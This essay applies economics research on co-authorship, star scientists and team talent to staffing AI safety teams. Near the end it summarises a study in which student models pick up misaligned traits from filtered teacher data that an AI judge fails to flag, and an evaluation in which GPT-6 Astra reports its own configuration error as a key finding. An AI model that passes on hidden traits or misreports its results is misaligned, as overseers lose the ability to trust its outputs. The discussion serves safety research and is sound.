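The correction explains only a small part of the difference from Ahmadpoor and Jones, since even the uncorrected estimate was far above −1.49. Some of the rest may come from studying only economics, or from measuring journal quality instead of citations. Both studies find that co-authors are complements, but they differ greatly on how much a weaker co-author hurts a paper.

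Bonhomme and colleagues also estimated that average article quality would fall by 10%, from about 7.1 to 6.4, if economists had random co-authors. Economists tend to work with people of similar ability, and random pairing would break up many of the strong pairs.

### Where matching helps and where it doesn't

Using a single value of ρ means assuming that the same pattern holds at every level of ability. *Teams* (Bonhomme, 2021) drops this assumption. Bonhomme studied 4,825 economists who each published at least five articles between 1995 and 1999, and his data include 5,224 two-author articles. His model divides the economists into four types and estimates the average journal quality for each type working alone and for each combination of types.

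| | Alone | With type 1 | With type 2 | With type 3 | With type 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 2.44 | 11.27 |
| Type 2 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 1.61 | 4.07 |
| Type 3 | 2.56 | 2.44 | 1.61 | 3.81 | 10.12 |
| Type 4 | 14.94 | 11.27 | 4.07 | 10.12 | 23.34 |

Type 4 is by far the strongest, but it makes up 29% of the sample, so these aren't just a few famous economists.

With two economists of type 4 and two of type 3, matched pairs produce 23.34 + 3.81 = 27.15 and mixed pairs produce 2 × 10.12 = 20.24. The next table shows the same comparison for every combination of types.

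| Types | Two matched pairs | Two mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 27.15 | 20.24 |
| 4 and 2 | 23.93 | 8.14 |
| 4 and 1 | 23.93 | 22.54 |
| 3 and 2 | 4.40 | 3.22 |
| 3 and 1 | 4.40 | 4.88 |
| 2 and 1 | 1.18 | 1.68 |

Type 4s should work with each other rather than with any other type, but type 1s do more good with type 2s or 3s than with each other. Bonhomme also calculated the best arrangement for all the economists at once, and it likewise clustered the top economists but not the bottom ones.

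The comparison between types 4 and 1 is close, and the evidence behind it is weak. A type 4 does much better with a type 1 than with a type 2, which is odd because type 2s do slightly better than type 1s when working alone. In another version of the model, which also estimates who chooses to work with whom, pairs of types 1 and 4 hardly occur. Bonhomme warns that we therefore can't judge the gains from such pairs with confidence. The few type 1s who do work with a type 4 may also be unusual, such as promising students.

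Complementarity explains only about 2% of the variation in quality among two-author articles. Differences between individual authors explain about 30%, and more than half comes from things the model doesn't include, such as luck or the quality of the idea. A small share of the variation is compatible with a large gain from matching, so the 2% figure doesn't mean directors can ignore who works with whom. If there were only types 3 and 4, and each was equally likely to work with either type, complementarity would explain about 6% of the variation in average quality, even though matching would raise the total by 34%. Nearly all of the variation would come from type 4s being better whoever they work with, which regrouping people can't change.

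The table doesn't show that people should work in pairs rather than alone. Two type 4s can produce one article of quality 23.34 together, or two articles with a combined quality of 29.88 separately. They should collaborate if a joint article takes each half as long as a solo article, but not if it takes just as long. Bonhomme points out that choosing between solo and joint work would require data on the downsides of teamwork, such as the effort it takes.

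Bonhomme repeated the analysis for inventors of computer and communications technology, using citations to their patents. Two inventors of the best type and two of the next best would get 140 citations if each worked with their own type and 107 if the types were mixed. As with the economists, types 1 and 3 did better in mixed pairs. The strongest pairs also kept their advantage in patents from 2000 to 2005, which Bonhomme had not used to classify the inventors.

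But the result for inventors is less robust. Complementarity explained 5–8% of the variation in the main model and less than 1% in the version that also estimates who works with whom. For economists, the gain from putting the strongest people together appeared in every version.

### What if more than one person leads?

These formulas treat co-authors as interchangeable apart from their ability, but often one person directs a project and the others carry it out. *Flat teams drive scientific innovation* (Xu, Wu and Evans, 2022) studied this division of roles using 89,575 statements in which researchers described their contributions to papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*. It classed people as leaders if they conceived, designed or supervised the research, interpreted the results or wrote the paper, and as support if they only collected data, ran analyses or commented.

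A team's lead ratio is the share of its authors who are leaders. A six-person team with one leader has a ratio of 0.17 and is hierarchical, while one with five leaders has a ratio of 0.83 and is fairly flat. Most papers have no statement of who did what, so Xu, Wu and Evans trained a model to predict each author's role and applied it to 16.4 million papers published between 1950 and 2015.

Flatter teams were more likely to combine topics that rarely appear together. Their papers got fewer citations in the first ten years but more after twenty. Leaders published more in hierarchical teams, and supporting authors published more in flat ones. A strong scientist with several assistants may therefore look very productive partly because the assistants publish less than they would in a flatter team.

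*Quantifying hierarchy in scientific teams* (2022) uses regressions to compare papers by the same scientist, controlling for team size, funding and the authors' career ages. It suggests that making a supporting author a leader may increase novelty more than changing team size. If so, an organisation could get some of the benefit without moving anyone. But Xu, Wu and Evans acknowledge that the causes of these patterns remain unclear. For example, a safe project with an obvious plan may need only one leader and may be less novel whoever runs it.

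A flat team isn't necessarily a strong one, since two beginners can share the lead. But the model predicts who led a paper partly from how long people have been publishing and how often others have cited them, so it is likely to classify a team of several accomplished scientists as flat. Some of the apparent benefit of sharing leadership could therefore come from grouping strong people together, although the regressions control for career age, which should reduce this problem.

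Xu, Wu and Evans also found that flat teams' papers were more disruptive, meaning that later papers tended to cite them without citing the work they built on. This result is less reliable because papers with many references look less disruptive. The longer a paper's reference list, the more likely a later paper is to cite something on it. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) found that small teams scored as more disruptive on the standard index but also cited fewer references. When they removed references at random until small and large teams had lists of similar length, the large teams scored higher.

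Huang and Xie didn't study hierarchy, so they haven't shown that the result for flat teams is wrong. But if hierarchical teams cite more references, they will look less disruptive for that reason alone. The findings on novelty and citations avoid this problem because they don't use the disruption index. LMU Munich's *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* tested many ways of doing the team-size analysis and found that small teams scored higher, but that the size of the gap depended heavily on the method. It concluded that the effects were too small to justify major changes in science policy.

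*Beginner's Charm* (2025) similarly found that teams with a higher share of first-time authors produced papers that were slightly more disruptive and combined ideas in more unusual ways. The correlation with disruption was 0.11, so the share of beginners explains only about 1% of the variation. Still, this is a reason not to assume that an inexperienced co-author makes a paper worse in every way. A beginner might lower a paper's citations but contribute an idea that nobody else on the team would have had.

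Researchers also disagree about whether teams are becoming more hierarchical. Xu, Wu and Evans estimated that the share of teams in which fewer than half the authors lead rose from 50% in 1950 to 70% in 2015. *Not Just Large* (2026), which used 150,817 papers with contribution statements, found teams becoming flatter in every country it studied. Xu, Wu and Evans relied on predicted roles for decades when journals didn't publish such statements, so the long-run trend is uncertain.

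### Would the same results hold if a director chose the teams?

A director who reassigns researchers will create pairs that would not have formed on their own. Bonhomme's estimates apply to such pairs only if people who work together don't have better or worse projects than people of the same types who don't. He calls this assumption restrictive. To see how it could fail, suppose strong researchers contribute 10 each, weak ones contribute 4 each, and their contributions simply add. A strong pair and a weak pair together produce 20 + 8 = 28, the same as two mixed pairs. Now suppose strong researchers save their best ideas, worth an extra 6, for projects with each other. The strong pair then produces 26, and matching appears to add 6, even though the ideas would have been worth just as much in a mixed pair.

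The error can also go the other way. A leading scientist who agrees to work with a beginner has probably picked an exceptional one. Existing mixed pairs would then do better than pairs a director formed by assigning beginners to leading scientists at random.

Badev (2026), in *Team Stability*, studied 449 economists at the US Federal Reserve Board, who wrote 1,918 papers between 2007 and 2019. In his model, a team survives only if every member would rather stay than leave or start a project alone. A version without this condition predicted 26% more cases of people in teams they would prefer to leave than the data contained. So most of what we can observe about these co-authors comes from teams that suited their members. The main exceptions were some large teams of newly arrived economists, which the institution seems to have assigned.

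The Board's economists do policy work as well as research. Badev also simulated giving more of the policy work to experienced economists, a change an employer could make without choosing anyone's co-authors. In the simulation, newer economists wrote 18% more papers and gained collaborators, while those with nine or more years at the Board wrote 7% fewer, and the total rose by 2.6%. This spreads strong people across functions, but the simulation counts papers and doesn't measure their quality. If the experienced economists' papers are much better, research could suffer even as the number of papers rises.

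Citations and journal scores are imperfect measures of research quality. If fame attracts citations, as Adler's account of stardom suggests, two famous co-authors would get more of them than one, even if the research were no better. Journal scores also weight the top journals very heavily. In Bonhomme's data, an article by two type 4s is worth about 35 times as much as the median solo article. A director who thinks that ratio is too high should expect less from clustering, and one who cares about results that companies use but nobody cites may learn little from either measure.

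A weak co-author may also be a sign of a small project rather than the cause of a poor result. Suppose a professor with an index of 20 keeps her most ambitious ideas for herself and gives a student a modest one, which would get about 16 citations whoever worked on it. A stronger co-author would have added almost nothing to the paper and would have had less time for better projects. Yet the formula implies that this co-author would have raised the paper's citations to 41, because it attributes the difference to the student's low index.

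The professor may also have chosen the project because it was a good way to teach the student. Bonhomme's model treats each person's type as fixed over the five years of data, so if the student later writes much better papers alone, the model doesn't count that as a benefit of the collaboration. None of these estimates include the help that strong researchers give to colleagues who never co-author a paper with them.

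## Do top researchers raise the output of those around them?

Researchers might help colleagues without writing papers with them, by commenting on a draft, suggesting a problem or setting a high standard. This help is hard to measure because good departments hire good people. If a chemist at a famous university publishes a lot, her colleagues may have helped her, or she may have got the job because she was already productive. A new laboratory could also have raised everyone's output. The most useful evidence therefore comes from cases where researchers gained or lost colleagues for reasons unrelated to their own work.

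### Losing colleagues in 1933

In April 1933, the new Nazi government passed a law removing Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the German civil service, which included most professors. By the end of 1934, universities had dismissed 13.6% of their physicists, 13.1% of their chemists and 18.3% of their mathematicians, among them Albert Einstein and John von Neumann. Some departments lost several people and others lost none.

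Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, used this difference to study the scientists who stayed. He followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938, and compared how output changed in departments with and without dismissals. If, for example, the scientists who stayed published 10% less after 1933 in both kinds of department, the loss of colleagues probably wasn't the reason.

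The dismissed scientists were often among the best in their fields, and universities couldn't fill most of their posts straight away. But Waldinger found no evidence that losing them reduced the output of their remaining colleagues. He found none even among colleagues with the same specialism, such as the theoretical physicists in a physics department. In the version published in 2012, Waldinger reports that "even very high-quality scientists" had no effect on the productivity of their local peers.

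Losing a co-author did reduce a scientist's output. In the 2009 version, the fall was about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry for a co-author of average quality, and larger for a better one. Mathematicians wrote together too rarely for Waldinger to test this. Former co-authors who hadn't written with the dismissed colleague in the previous four years saw no fall in output. Some of the fall may be joint papers that the pair never wrote, although Waldinger also found signs that co-authors had helped each other in other ways.

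An undated version of *Peer Effects in Science* found that the quality of the local faculty was very important for how doctoral students turned out, but made no difference to professors. Its explanation is that young researchers don't yet have a professional network outside their own university.

The results for departments and co-authors are compatible, because many co-authors worked at different universities. A drop in a few people's output would also be hard to detect in a department's average. If one in ten of the remaining scientists had recently written with a dismissed colleague, and each of them produced 13% less, the department's average output would fall by only 1.3%.

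The dismissals could have affected science in other ways, such as by changing funding or opening up chances of promotion. Waldinger checked changes in funding and incentives, and the number of committed Nazis in each department, and concluded that these were unlikely to explain his results. It is less certain that the results apply today. Scientists in the 1930s wrote to each other often but had no email, so local colleagues probably mattered more then than now. But far more research now takes place in teams.

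In the O-ring model, losing a strong colleague lowers the value of everyone else's work on the same product. Co-authors are a team in this sense, but most members of a university department aren't, because they write different papers. Waldinger's results are therefore a reason to doubt that strong researchers gain much from sharing a building while working on separate projects, but they don't weaken the case for putting strong researchers on the same project.

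### When a star dies

A scientist's sudden death also removes a colleague for reasons unrelated to other people's work. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 leading American life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1979 and 2003, all 67 or younger and still doing research. The final version appeared in 2010, but the detailed results below come from the 2009 revision.

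They tracked 5,267 of the stars' co-authors, all with posts at US medical schools. They compared nearly all of them with similar scientists whose star co-author hadn't died. To adjust for quality, they weighted each paper by how often other researchers cited its journal.

After the star's death, co-authors' output fell by about 8%, or about 5% leaving out papers written with the star, so most of the loss was in work that the star hadn't co-written. The decline took three or four years to become clear, and output never recovered. Grief would probably have caused a sharp fall and then a recovery. The delay makes more sense if co-authors were still working through the star's last ideas, or were still funded by grants they had won while the star was alive.

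The average star had 47 co-authors, so a loss of 5% each added up to about as much as if two or three of them had stopped work altogether.

The size of the loss depended on who the co-author was. The percentages in the table follow from the paper's estimates.

| Co-authors | Fall in output |
|---|---|
| At the same institution as the star | 5% |
| At other institutions | 9% |
| Closest quarter by research topic | 17% |
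| Everyone else | 6% |
| Of the most heavily cited stars | 11% |
| Of other stars | 3% |

Working at the same institution as the star made no clear difference. People who did lost slightly less output, but the gap could easily be chance. It may also be misleading, since an institution may compensate the people a star leaves behind.

Closeness in ideas seems to have mattered more. Azoulay and colleagues measured it by how many of the subject keywords on a co-author's other papers also appeared on the star's. The difference between 17% and 6% is only borderline significant, and a finer comparison of all four quarters couldn't rule out that they were equal. The difference by citations is weaker still. But both differences fit the explanation that stars supply ideas. Three other explanations did worse, since co-authors lost no more when the star had sat on a grant-awarding committee, controlled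 a lot of funding, or was unusually well connected.

Some personal contact still seems necessary. The few co-authors who had only appeared with the star in the middle of long author lists, and may hardly have met them, lost nothing on average. The study doesn't cover people who read the star's papers but never wrote with them.

It is also uncertain how much science as a whole lost. Azoulay and colleagues point out that when one group of researchers shrinks after its star dies, another may grow to take its place. The fall in co-authors' output after a death also doesn't measure everything the star contributed, since co-authors keep what they have already learned.

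### When a star arrives

Both of those studies concern losses, but a director is more likely to be deciding whether to hire someone. *How stars matter* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) covers 140 evolutionary biology departments in the United States and Canada between 1980 and 2008. Scientists were counted as stars if citations to their past papers put them in the top 10% of the field. In that period, 106 of the departments hired at least one star.

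After the first star arrived, the department's output per scientist rose by about 46%, not counting the star's own papers. Hardly any of this increase came from scientists who were already there.

| Group | Change after the star arrived |
|---|---|
| All incumbents | 6% lower output (could be chance) |
| Incumbents who had cited the star | 96% higher output |
| Other incumbents | 16% lower output (could be chance) |
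| New recruits | 64% better publication record on arrival |

Only 9% of incumbents had cited the star. This group's output nearly doubled, but it started so low that the gain was about a tenth of a citation-weighted paper per person per year. Much of the gain seems to have come from working with the star directly. When Agrawal and colleagues accounted for joint papers, the effect shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. The other incumbents may have lost out because money and posts moved towards the star's subject.

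The recruits explain most of the department's improvement. Better people joined once the star was there, including people who worked on different topics. Losing a star seems to make recruiting harder. Agrawal and colleagues cite a later study, Waldinger (2016), which found that German departments that lost stars produced much less afterwards because they struggled to attract other successful scientists. So a department can suffer badly from losing a star even if none of the remaining staff becomes less productive.

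After a star arrived, total output rose by about three quarters in departments outside the top 25 but hardly changed in the top 25. Incumbents in the top 25 produced about 46% less. Some loss would make sense if the star drew resources away from other subjects, but a loss this large suggests that something else changed in those departments too.

Stars choose where to work, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from dismissals and deaths. A department with a large new donation might hire a star and then several other good people, and it would have improved even without the star. Agrawal and colleagues tried to rule this out. They found that output wasn't already rising before the star came. Developmental biology at the same universities didn't improve in the same way, though it would probably have shared in any general increase in funding. Controlling for research grants also made little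 difference. They still advise caution about treating the star as the cause.

Even if the star causes the department's output to rise, science as a whole may not gain. Suppose the star attracts a researcher who would have produced 10 units of research at a rival department. If the recruit still produces 10 units, the department gains 10, the rival loses 10, and the field gains nothing. If working near the star raises the recruit's output to 11, the field gains 1. Agrawal and colleagues think their results fit a zero-sum reading, in which one department's gain is another's loss, better than one in which everybody gains.

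If a well-known safety researcher instead attracts somebody who would otherwise have worked on something unrelated, AI safety gains the full 10 units. An AI safety funder should therefore ask where a star's recruits are likely to come from, though the director who hires the star has less reason to care.

### Can a team have too much talent?

Strong colleagues might also get in each other's way, as Benzell suggested about basketball stars. *The Too-Much-Talent Effect* (Swaab, Schaerer and colleagues, 2014) argued that this happens when people have to coordinate closely. Players who compete for status may focus less on helping the team, so adding another star could eventually make the team worse.

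They tested this on national football teams trying to qualify for the 2010 and 2014 World Cups, counting a player as top talent if he had a contract with one of the world's highest-earning clubs. In basketball and baseball, they counted players whose estimated contribution to their team's wins put them in the top third of the league. In football and basketball, more top talent helped up to a point, after which performance seemed to fall. Performance never fell in baseball, where players depend less on each other.

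The apparent fall depends on the type of curve that Swaab and colleagues fitted. If *t* is the share of top players in a team, the curve is

performance = *a* + *bt* − *ct*²

When *b* and *c* are positive, this curve always peaks at *t* = *b*/(2*c*) and then falls. So even if actual performance rises quickly and then levels off, the curve will eventually fall, perhaps at values of *t* that very few teams have.

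In football, the estimates without control variables are *b* = 5.95 and *c* = 4.98, which put the peak at about 60% top players. The average team had only 7%. Gelman (2016), in *Should this paper in Psychological Science be retracted?*, redrew the curve for teams with up to 50% top players and found no decline. He concluded that the data were equally consistent with a decline among the most talented teams and with no decline. After earlier criticism by Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn, Swaab and colleagues had accepted that their strongest claim "may not be as robust as we initially thought".

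Gula, Vaci and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the basketball data in *Never Too Much*. Only 27 of the 297 team seasons lay beyond the peak of the fitted curve. They fitted two straight lines instead of a curve, one for teams with less talent and one for teams with more. If too much talent were harmful, the second line should slope downwards, but it was almost flat.

Gula and colleagues then repeated the test with 64 seasons of basketball, or 1,417 team seasons. Raising the share of top players by 10 percentage points went with a win rate about 7 percentage points higher among teams with fewer top players, and about 3 points higher among teams with more.

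*Never Too Much—More talent in football (always) leads to more success* (Long, Graf and Bilalić, 2024) used 780 observations from seven top European football leagues over 42 seasons. More talented clubs did better, and the benefit was as large at the highest levels of talent as anywhere else. The study covers clubs, so it doesn't directly test the original claim about national teams, but that claim was based on little data. The reanalyses don't support the claim that more talent makes a team worse.

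A team can benefit from another star even if that star would have added more elsewhere, so these results don't show that stars should play together. In the longer basketball data, extra talent added more than twice as many wins to teams with few top players as to teams with many. If research worked this way, it would be better to spread strong people across teams. In Long and colleagues' data, extra talent was worth about the same everywhere, so total output wouldn't depend on how people were grouped. Under O-ring production, extra talent would be worth more on the stronger team.

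Sport is a poor guide to which of these patterns holds in research. A basketball team can have only five players on the court, so some stars have to sit on the bench. One team's win is also another's loss, and no team can win more than all its games, whereas two research teams can both make important discoveries. The basketball measure of talent is also partly circular, because it estimates how many wins each player contributed.

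Status conflict may still be a problem in other kinds of work. Swaab and colleagues cite a study by Groysberg, Polzer and Elfenbein, which found that a high proportion of high-status members can harm teams of financial analysts. Those teams are more like research groups than basketball teams are. But even in the sports data, Swaab and colleagues didn't measure conflict directly. They inferred it from measures such as passes that led to baskets, and acknowledged that later research should test it.

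### Which benefits need a shared employer?

Established researchers seem to benefit from their collaborators, wherever they are based. Waldinger found no effect on local colleagues, but the 2009 version of his paper also found that people suffered when they lost a co-author. Azoulay and colleagues found a lasting loss, but it was no greater among people at the same institution. Agrawal and colleagues contrast the two studies and suggest that teamwork has become more important since the 1930s. That may be true, but the findings are closer than they seem.

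A shared employer may still help these partnerships to begin. Waldinger's co-author results and *Superstar Extinction* both start with people who had already written together, so they can't show how many of those pairs would never have met if they had always worked in different cities. The incumbents who gained from a star's arrival gained largely by starting to work with the star. Once a partnership exists, it may well survive a move, since only about 12% of the co-authors in *Superstar Extinction* were at the star's institution when the star died.

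Mentoring depends more on being in the same place, at least for students. Former students of the stars lost no more than other co-authors did, but they had already learned from the star and found faculty jobs. Azoulay and colleagues also left out anyone who had finished training less than five years before the death. They found that the loss was smaller for older co-authors, and close to zero for those more than 25 years into their careers. So a junior researcher probably has more to gain than a senior one from joining a star's organisation.

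Other effects need people to work side by side. Waldinger mentions a study by Mas and Moretti in which supermarket cashiers worked faster alongside very productive colleagues. Stars also have to share a project to compete over who leads it, so an organisation could employ two and avoid some of the conflict by giving each their own team. They might still compete for money and new posts, as the biologists who worked on other subjects seem to have done.

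How much colleagues gain also depends on how willing the star is to help. Alexander Oettl, who co-wrote *How stars matter*, had earlier studied the deaths of immunologists, using the acknowledgements in papers to judge how helpful each had been. When a very helpful scientist died, their co-authors published as many papers as before, but the quality fell. An employer who looks only at a candidate's own publications would miss this contribution.

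## Which model fits a safety research team?

A safety research project goes through several steps, and different economic models fit different steps. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a good example. AI companies often train one AI model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher, after removing any outputs they don't like. The paper shows that the student can pick up the teacher's traits anyway. When a teacher instructed to love owls produced only lists of numbers, a student trained on those lists began to name owls as its favourite animal. Other students picked up a tendency to give violent or antisocial answers.

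The paper has nine authors from six organisations, including Anthropic, the research group Truthful AI and the University of California, Berkeley, so people can work on the same project without having the same employer.

### Choosing the question

The project grew out of an earlier study whose first author, Jan Betley, also worked on this one. In that study, models trained to write insecure code began to misbehave in unrelated ways. One of its experiments used lists of numbers, and some numbers, such as 666, have sinister associations that a model might learn from. Cloud and colleagues asked whether the misbehaviour would still spread if they removed such numbers.

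A team usually has time to pursue only one of its ideas, so coming up with ideas has a best-shot outcome, meaning that the result depends on the team's best idea. This favours putting strong people in different teams.

An idea may take an hour to explain and months to test. If two strong researchers in one team each have an idea worth 9, they can test one and give the other to a team whose own best idea is worth 6. The total is 18, the same as if the two had worked apart. So how researchers are grouped has little effect on which ideas get tested, if they share ideas freely and other teams are willing to take them. But researchers often prefer their own ideas, and someone who didn't think of a question may be slower to notice when the results suggest a more interesting one.

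### Running the experiment

The owl experiment had four main steps.

1. The researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls, and collected 30,000 of its number lists.
2. They threw out lists in the wrong format and kept 10,000 of the rest at random.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the same model on those lists.
4. They asked the new model for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

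The share of answers naming owls rose from 12% to more than 60%. Lists from a teacher without the instruction had no comparable effect.

A mistake at any of these steps could have ruined the experiment. If the word "owl" had slipped through in step 2, the result would have been trivial. If the researchers had trained an unrelated model in step 3, they would probably have found nothing. This looks like O-ring production, which seems to favour putting strong people together.

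However, only mistakes that nobody notices ruin the result. If a program crashes, someone fixes it and runs it again. Suppose two people share an experiment, and each person's skill, either 0.9 or 0.6, is their chance of doing their part correctly the first time. If the team catches and fixes three quarters of all mistakes, those chances rise to 0.975 and 0.9. The gain from clustering is the square of the gap between the two chances, so it falls by about 94%, from 0.09 to less than 0.006.

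The O-ring argument for clustering also requires the steps to be split among several people. One good engineer could run all four steps of the owl experiment, and the main problem would then be finding that engineer. Benzell thinks O-ring logic is strongest when the weak links are within one person, because somebody who is clever and strong but lazy is still a bad worker. Fradkin adds that poor presentation can ruin a scientist's career.

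Papers also often contain several experiments, so one failure needn't ruin the project. Cloud and colleagues repeated the test with computer code and with written solutions to maths problems, and ran a related one on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. If four experiments each had a 60% chance of being sound, and their errors were independent, at least one would be sound 97% of the time. But the language-model experiments all used the same basic procedure, so a flaw in it could have spoiled all of them. The strongest people should therefore design the parts that every experiment shares.

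### Checking the result

The obvious objection to the paper is that the data contained subtle references to owls that the filter missed. Finding such references is a backup task, because one successful check is enough to expose the problem.

Cloud and colleagues checked the number lists for hidden references in several ways. They read the most common lists and asked an AI model to look for references. They also put the lists in a model's prompt instead of training it on them, and its preferences didn't change. Then they trained models of a different type on the same lists. A hidden reference to owls should affect any model that can understand it, but the preference generally spread only between models that had started out the same. Finally, they proved that if a student and teacher start out identical, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher's outputs on any data will almost always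 move the student towards the teacher's traits too.

The maths experiment shows why different kinds of check are useful. Before training the student, Cloud and colleagues removed 56% of the misaligned teacher's solutions because the final answer was wrong or an AI judge flagged signs of misalignment. About 8% of the student's answers to unrelated questions were still misaligned, compared with under 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. The judge was little better than chance at distinguishing the two kinds of teacher. Either the solutions contained no visible signs of misalignment or the judge was bad at spotting them, and running the same judge again wouldn't settle which. The test with a different type of model is more informative because it doesn't depend on the judge.

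A second expert in the same method will probably miss many of the same mistakes as the first. The checks in this paper needed patience with raw data, experience training models and some mathematics, and few people have all three.

Because checking is a backup task, a director should spread strong checkers across projects. They don't have to leave their own teams to do this. Reviewing a project takes much less time than running it, so one excellent checker could review five projects a year.

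### Publishing it

Cloud and colleagues put their data and code online. This step fits the superstar model because any company can use the result at little cost.

But companies can copy mistakes as easily as discoveries. If ten companies change how they train models because of a false result, the mistake does ten times as much damage as it would at one company. Careful checking therefore matters most on the projects with the largest audiences. Publication also lets outsiders check the results by rerunning the experiments. Another group has already published a study of when these hidden traits spread.

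### Together or apart?

A simple example can combine these steps. Suppose two people work on each project. They pursue the better of their two ideas, and each does half of the experiment. If an idea is worth as much as the skill of the person who had it, the project produces

*y* = (higher skill) × (higher skill × lower skill)

The first term represents the idea and the second represents the experiment. This is Kremer and Maskin's formula for managers and assistants, although here neither researcher manages the other. The stronger researcher's skill counts twice because it determines the quality of the idea and half of the experiment.

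The table applies the formula to four people with skills of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. "Together" again means the two strongest people share a project, the larger one if the projects differ in size. In the second row, the teams catch three quarters of the mistakes in their experiments.

| | Projects worth 100 and 10: together | Projects worth 100 and 10: apart | Two projects worth 55: together | Two projects worth 55: apart |
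|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes caught | 75.1 | 53.5 | 52.0 | 53.5 |
| Three quarters caught | 90.4 | 86.9 | 73.8 | 86.9 |

If the projects are equally important, strong people should work separately, and good checking raises the advantage of separating them from 3% to 18%. If one project is worth ten times as much as the other, strong people should work on it together, but good checking cuts the advantage of doing so from 40% to 4%. A director who wants to spread strong people out should therefore improve the checking first.

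The evidence on co-authors favours clustering more than this example does, since the strongest economists wrote much better papers together than with weaker colleagues. But those co-authors chose each other, and mistakes in most of their work may be harder to catch than in a computer experiment that anyone can rerun.

### Small teams or larger ones?

Some employers prefer a few exceptional people to a larger, more mixed group, an idea often called talent density. Critics usually reply that a larger team can do more and that junior people have to learn somewhere. The better choice depends partly on how many mistakes the team catches.

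Suppose a project has four tasks, each of which takes one person a month. Three people with a skill of 0.9 can finish three projects in four months. If they hire a fourth person with a skill of 0.6 to do one task in each project, they can finish four projects in the same time.

| | Sound projects, team of three | Sound projects, team of four |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes caught | 1.97 | 1.75 |
| Three quarters caught | 2.71 | 3.34 |

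Without checking, the new colleague ruins more projects than the extra time makes possible. With checking, the larger team produces 23% more sound work.

The larger team also produces more unsound work. Even with checking, it averages 0.66 wrong projects, compared with 0.29 for the smaller team. The smaller team is better if a wrong result does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a sound one does good. This could easily be true of a test that a company uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. It is less likely for early research, where a false lead mainly wastes other researchers' time.

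The example leaves out the new person's salary, the time spent checking their work and the extra meetings a larger team needs, all of which favour the small team. It also assumes the new person never improves. If they reach 0.9 after a year of working with strong colleagues, the larger team will be better whether or not anyone checks its work.

### What happens when AI runs the experiment?

All these examples assume that people do the work, but AI systems now do much of the coding and data analysis in research. That leaves researchers more time for their other tasks. Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* calls this the "focus" mechanism.

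*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* sets out their model. A worker has *h* hours to divide equally among *n* tasks, and the quality of each task is *a* times the hours spent on it. Output is the product of all the qualities. If a machine does *k* of the tasks with quality θ, output becomes

*y* = θᵏ × (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week on four tasks: choosing questions, running experiments, checking results and writing. The table scales quality so that ten hours on a task gives a quality of 1.

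| Tasks done by AI | Hours for each remaining task | Output if AI's quality is 0.5 | Output if AI's quality is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 13.3 | 1.19 | 2.84 |
| Two | 20 | 1.00 | 5.76 |
| Three | 40 | 0.50 | 6.91 |
| All four | – | 0.06 | 2.07 |

If a researcher has four tasks, it's worth giving one to an AI system that does it only half as well as the researcher did, because the researcher then has more time to do the other three well. Even if the AI does every task 20% better than the researcher did, it's best to leave one to the researcher, who can then spend the whole week on it.

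The size of these gains depends on assuming that doubling the time doubles the quality, which is unlikely for most research. If quality rises only with the square root of time, the AI must be at least 65% as good as the researcher, rather than 42%, for handing over one task to be worthwhile. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans lists whether freed time improves the remaining work as a question to answer for each occupation.

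Because the qualities of the tasks multiply together to determine output, automating one task changes the value of automating the others. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) adds that the order of the tasks matters, since AI can take over a block of neighbouring steps at once. Generating the number lists, filtering them, training the student and testing it would make a natural block. Having a person approve each step before the next one starts would lose much of the time saving, but it would also remove much of the risk that an early mistake spoils the later steps.

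*Workflows and Automation* gives a reason to expect little from automating only the first few tasks in a group of related tasks. People get better at a task by doing related ones, so they may keep doing some work that a machine could do. For example, a researcher who never reads raw outputs may become worse at noticing when something is wrong with a result.

### When the human is the weak link

In Marginal Revolution's *Does the O-Ring model hold for AIs?*, the economist Tyler Cowen imagined AI systems with an IQ of 160 working with people whose IQ is 120. The people might not understand the AI's best insights, or might make the process less reliable, so the quality of the final product could be closer to 120. He added that many safety problems have this structure. AI systems also have weaknesses, so two different models working together might also combine the worst of both.

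Cowen describes the O-ring model as one in which a process is no better than its weakest link. Kremer's version is less pessimistic because it multiplies skills. If a person has a skill of 0.6 and an AI system improves from 0.9 to 0.99, output still rises from 0.54 to 0.594. But better AI also makes the person's skill more valuable. Replacing someone at 0.6 with someone at 0.9 adds 0.15 to output when the AI's skill is 0.5, and almost 0.3 when it is 0.99.

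A safety team may be short of time as well as skill. If AI systems can run fifty experiments a week and a researcher can properly check five, the other forty-five wait or go unchecked. The team can let AI do some of the checking, but then it needs a way to catch mistakes that the AI systems share.

### What can AI do in a research team now?

Recent tests by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, suggest that AI is still often the weak link. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded them by its standards for employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that needed judgement.

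One mistake was the kind that makes an experiment an O-ring task. In a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Nothing crashed, so the flaw could have ended up in the paper unnoticed. A person who asked why so many answers were blank would probably have caught it.

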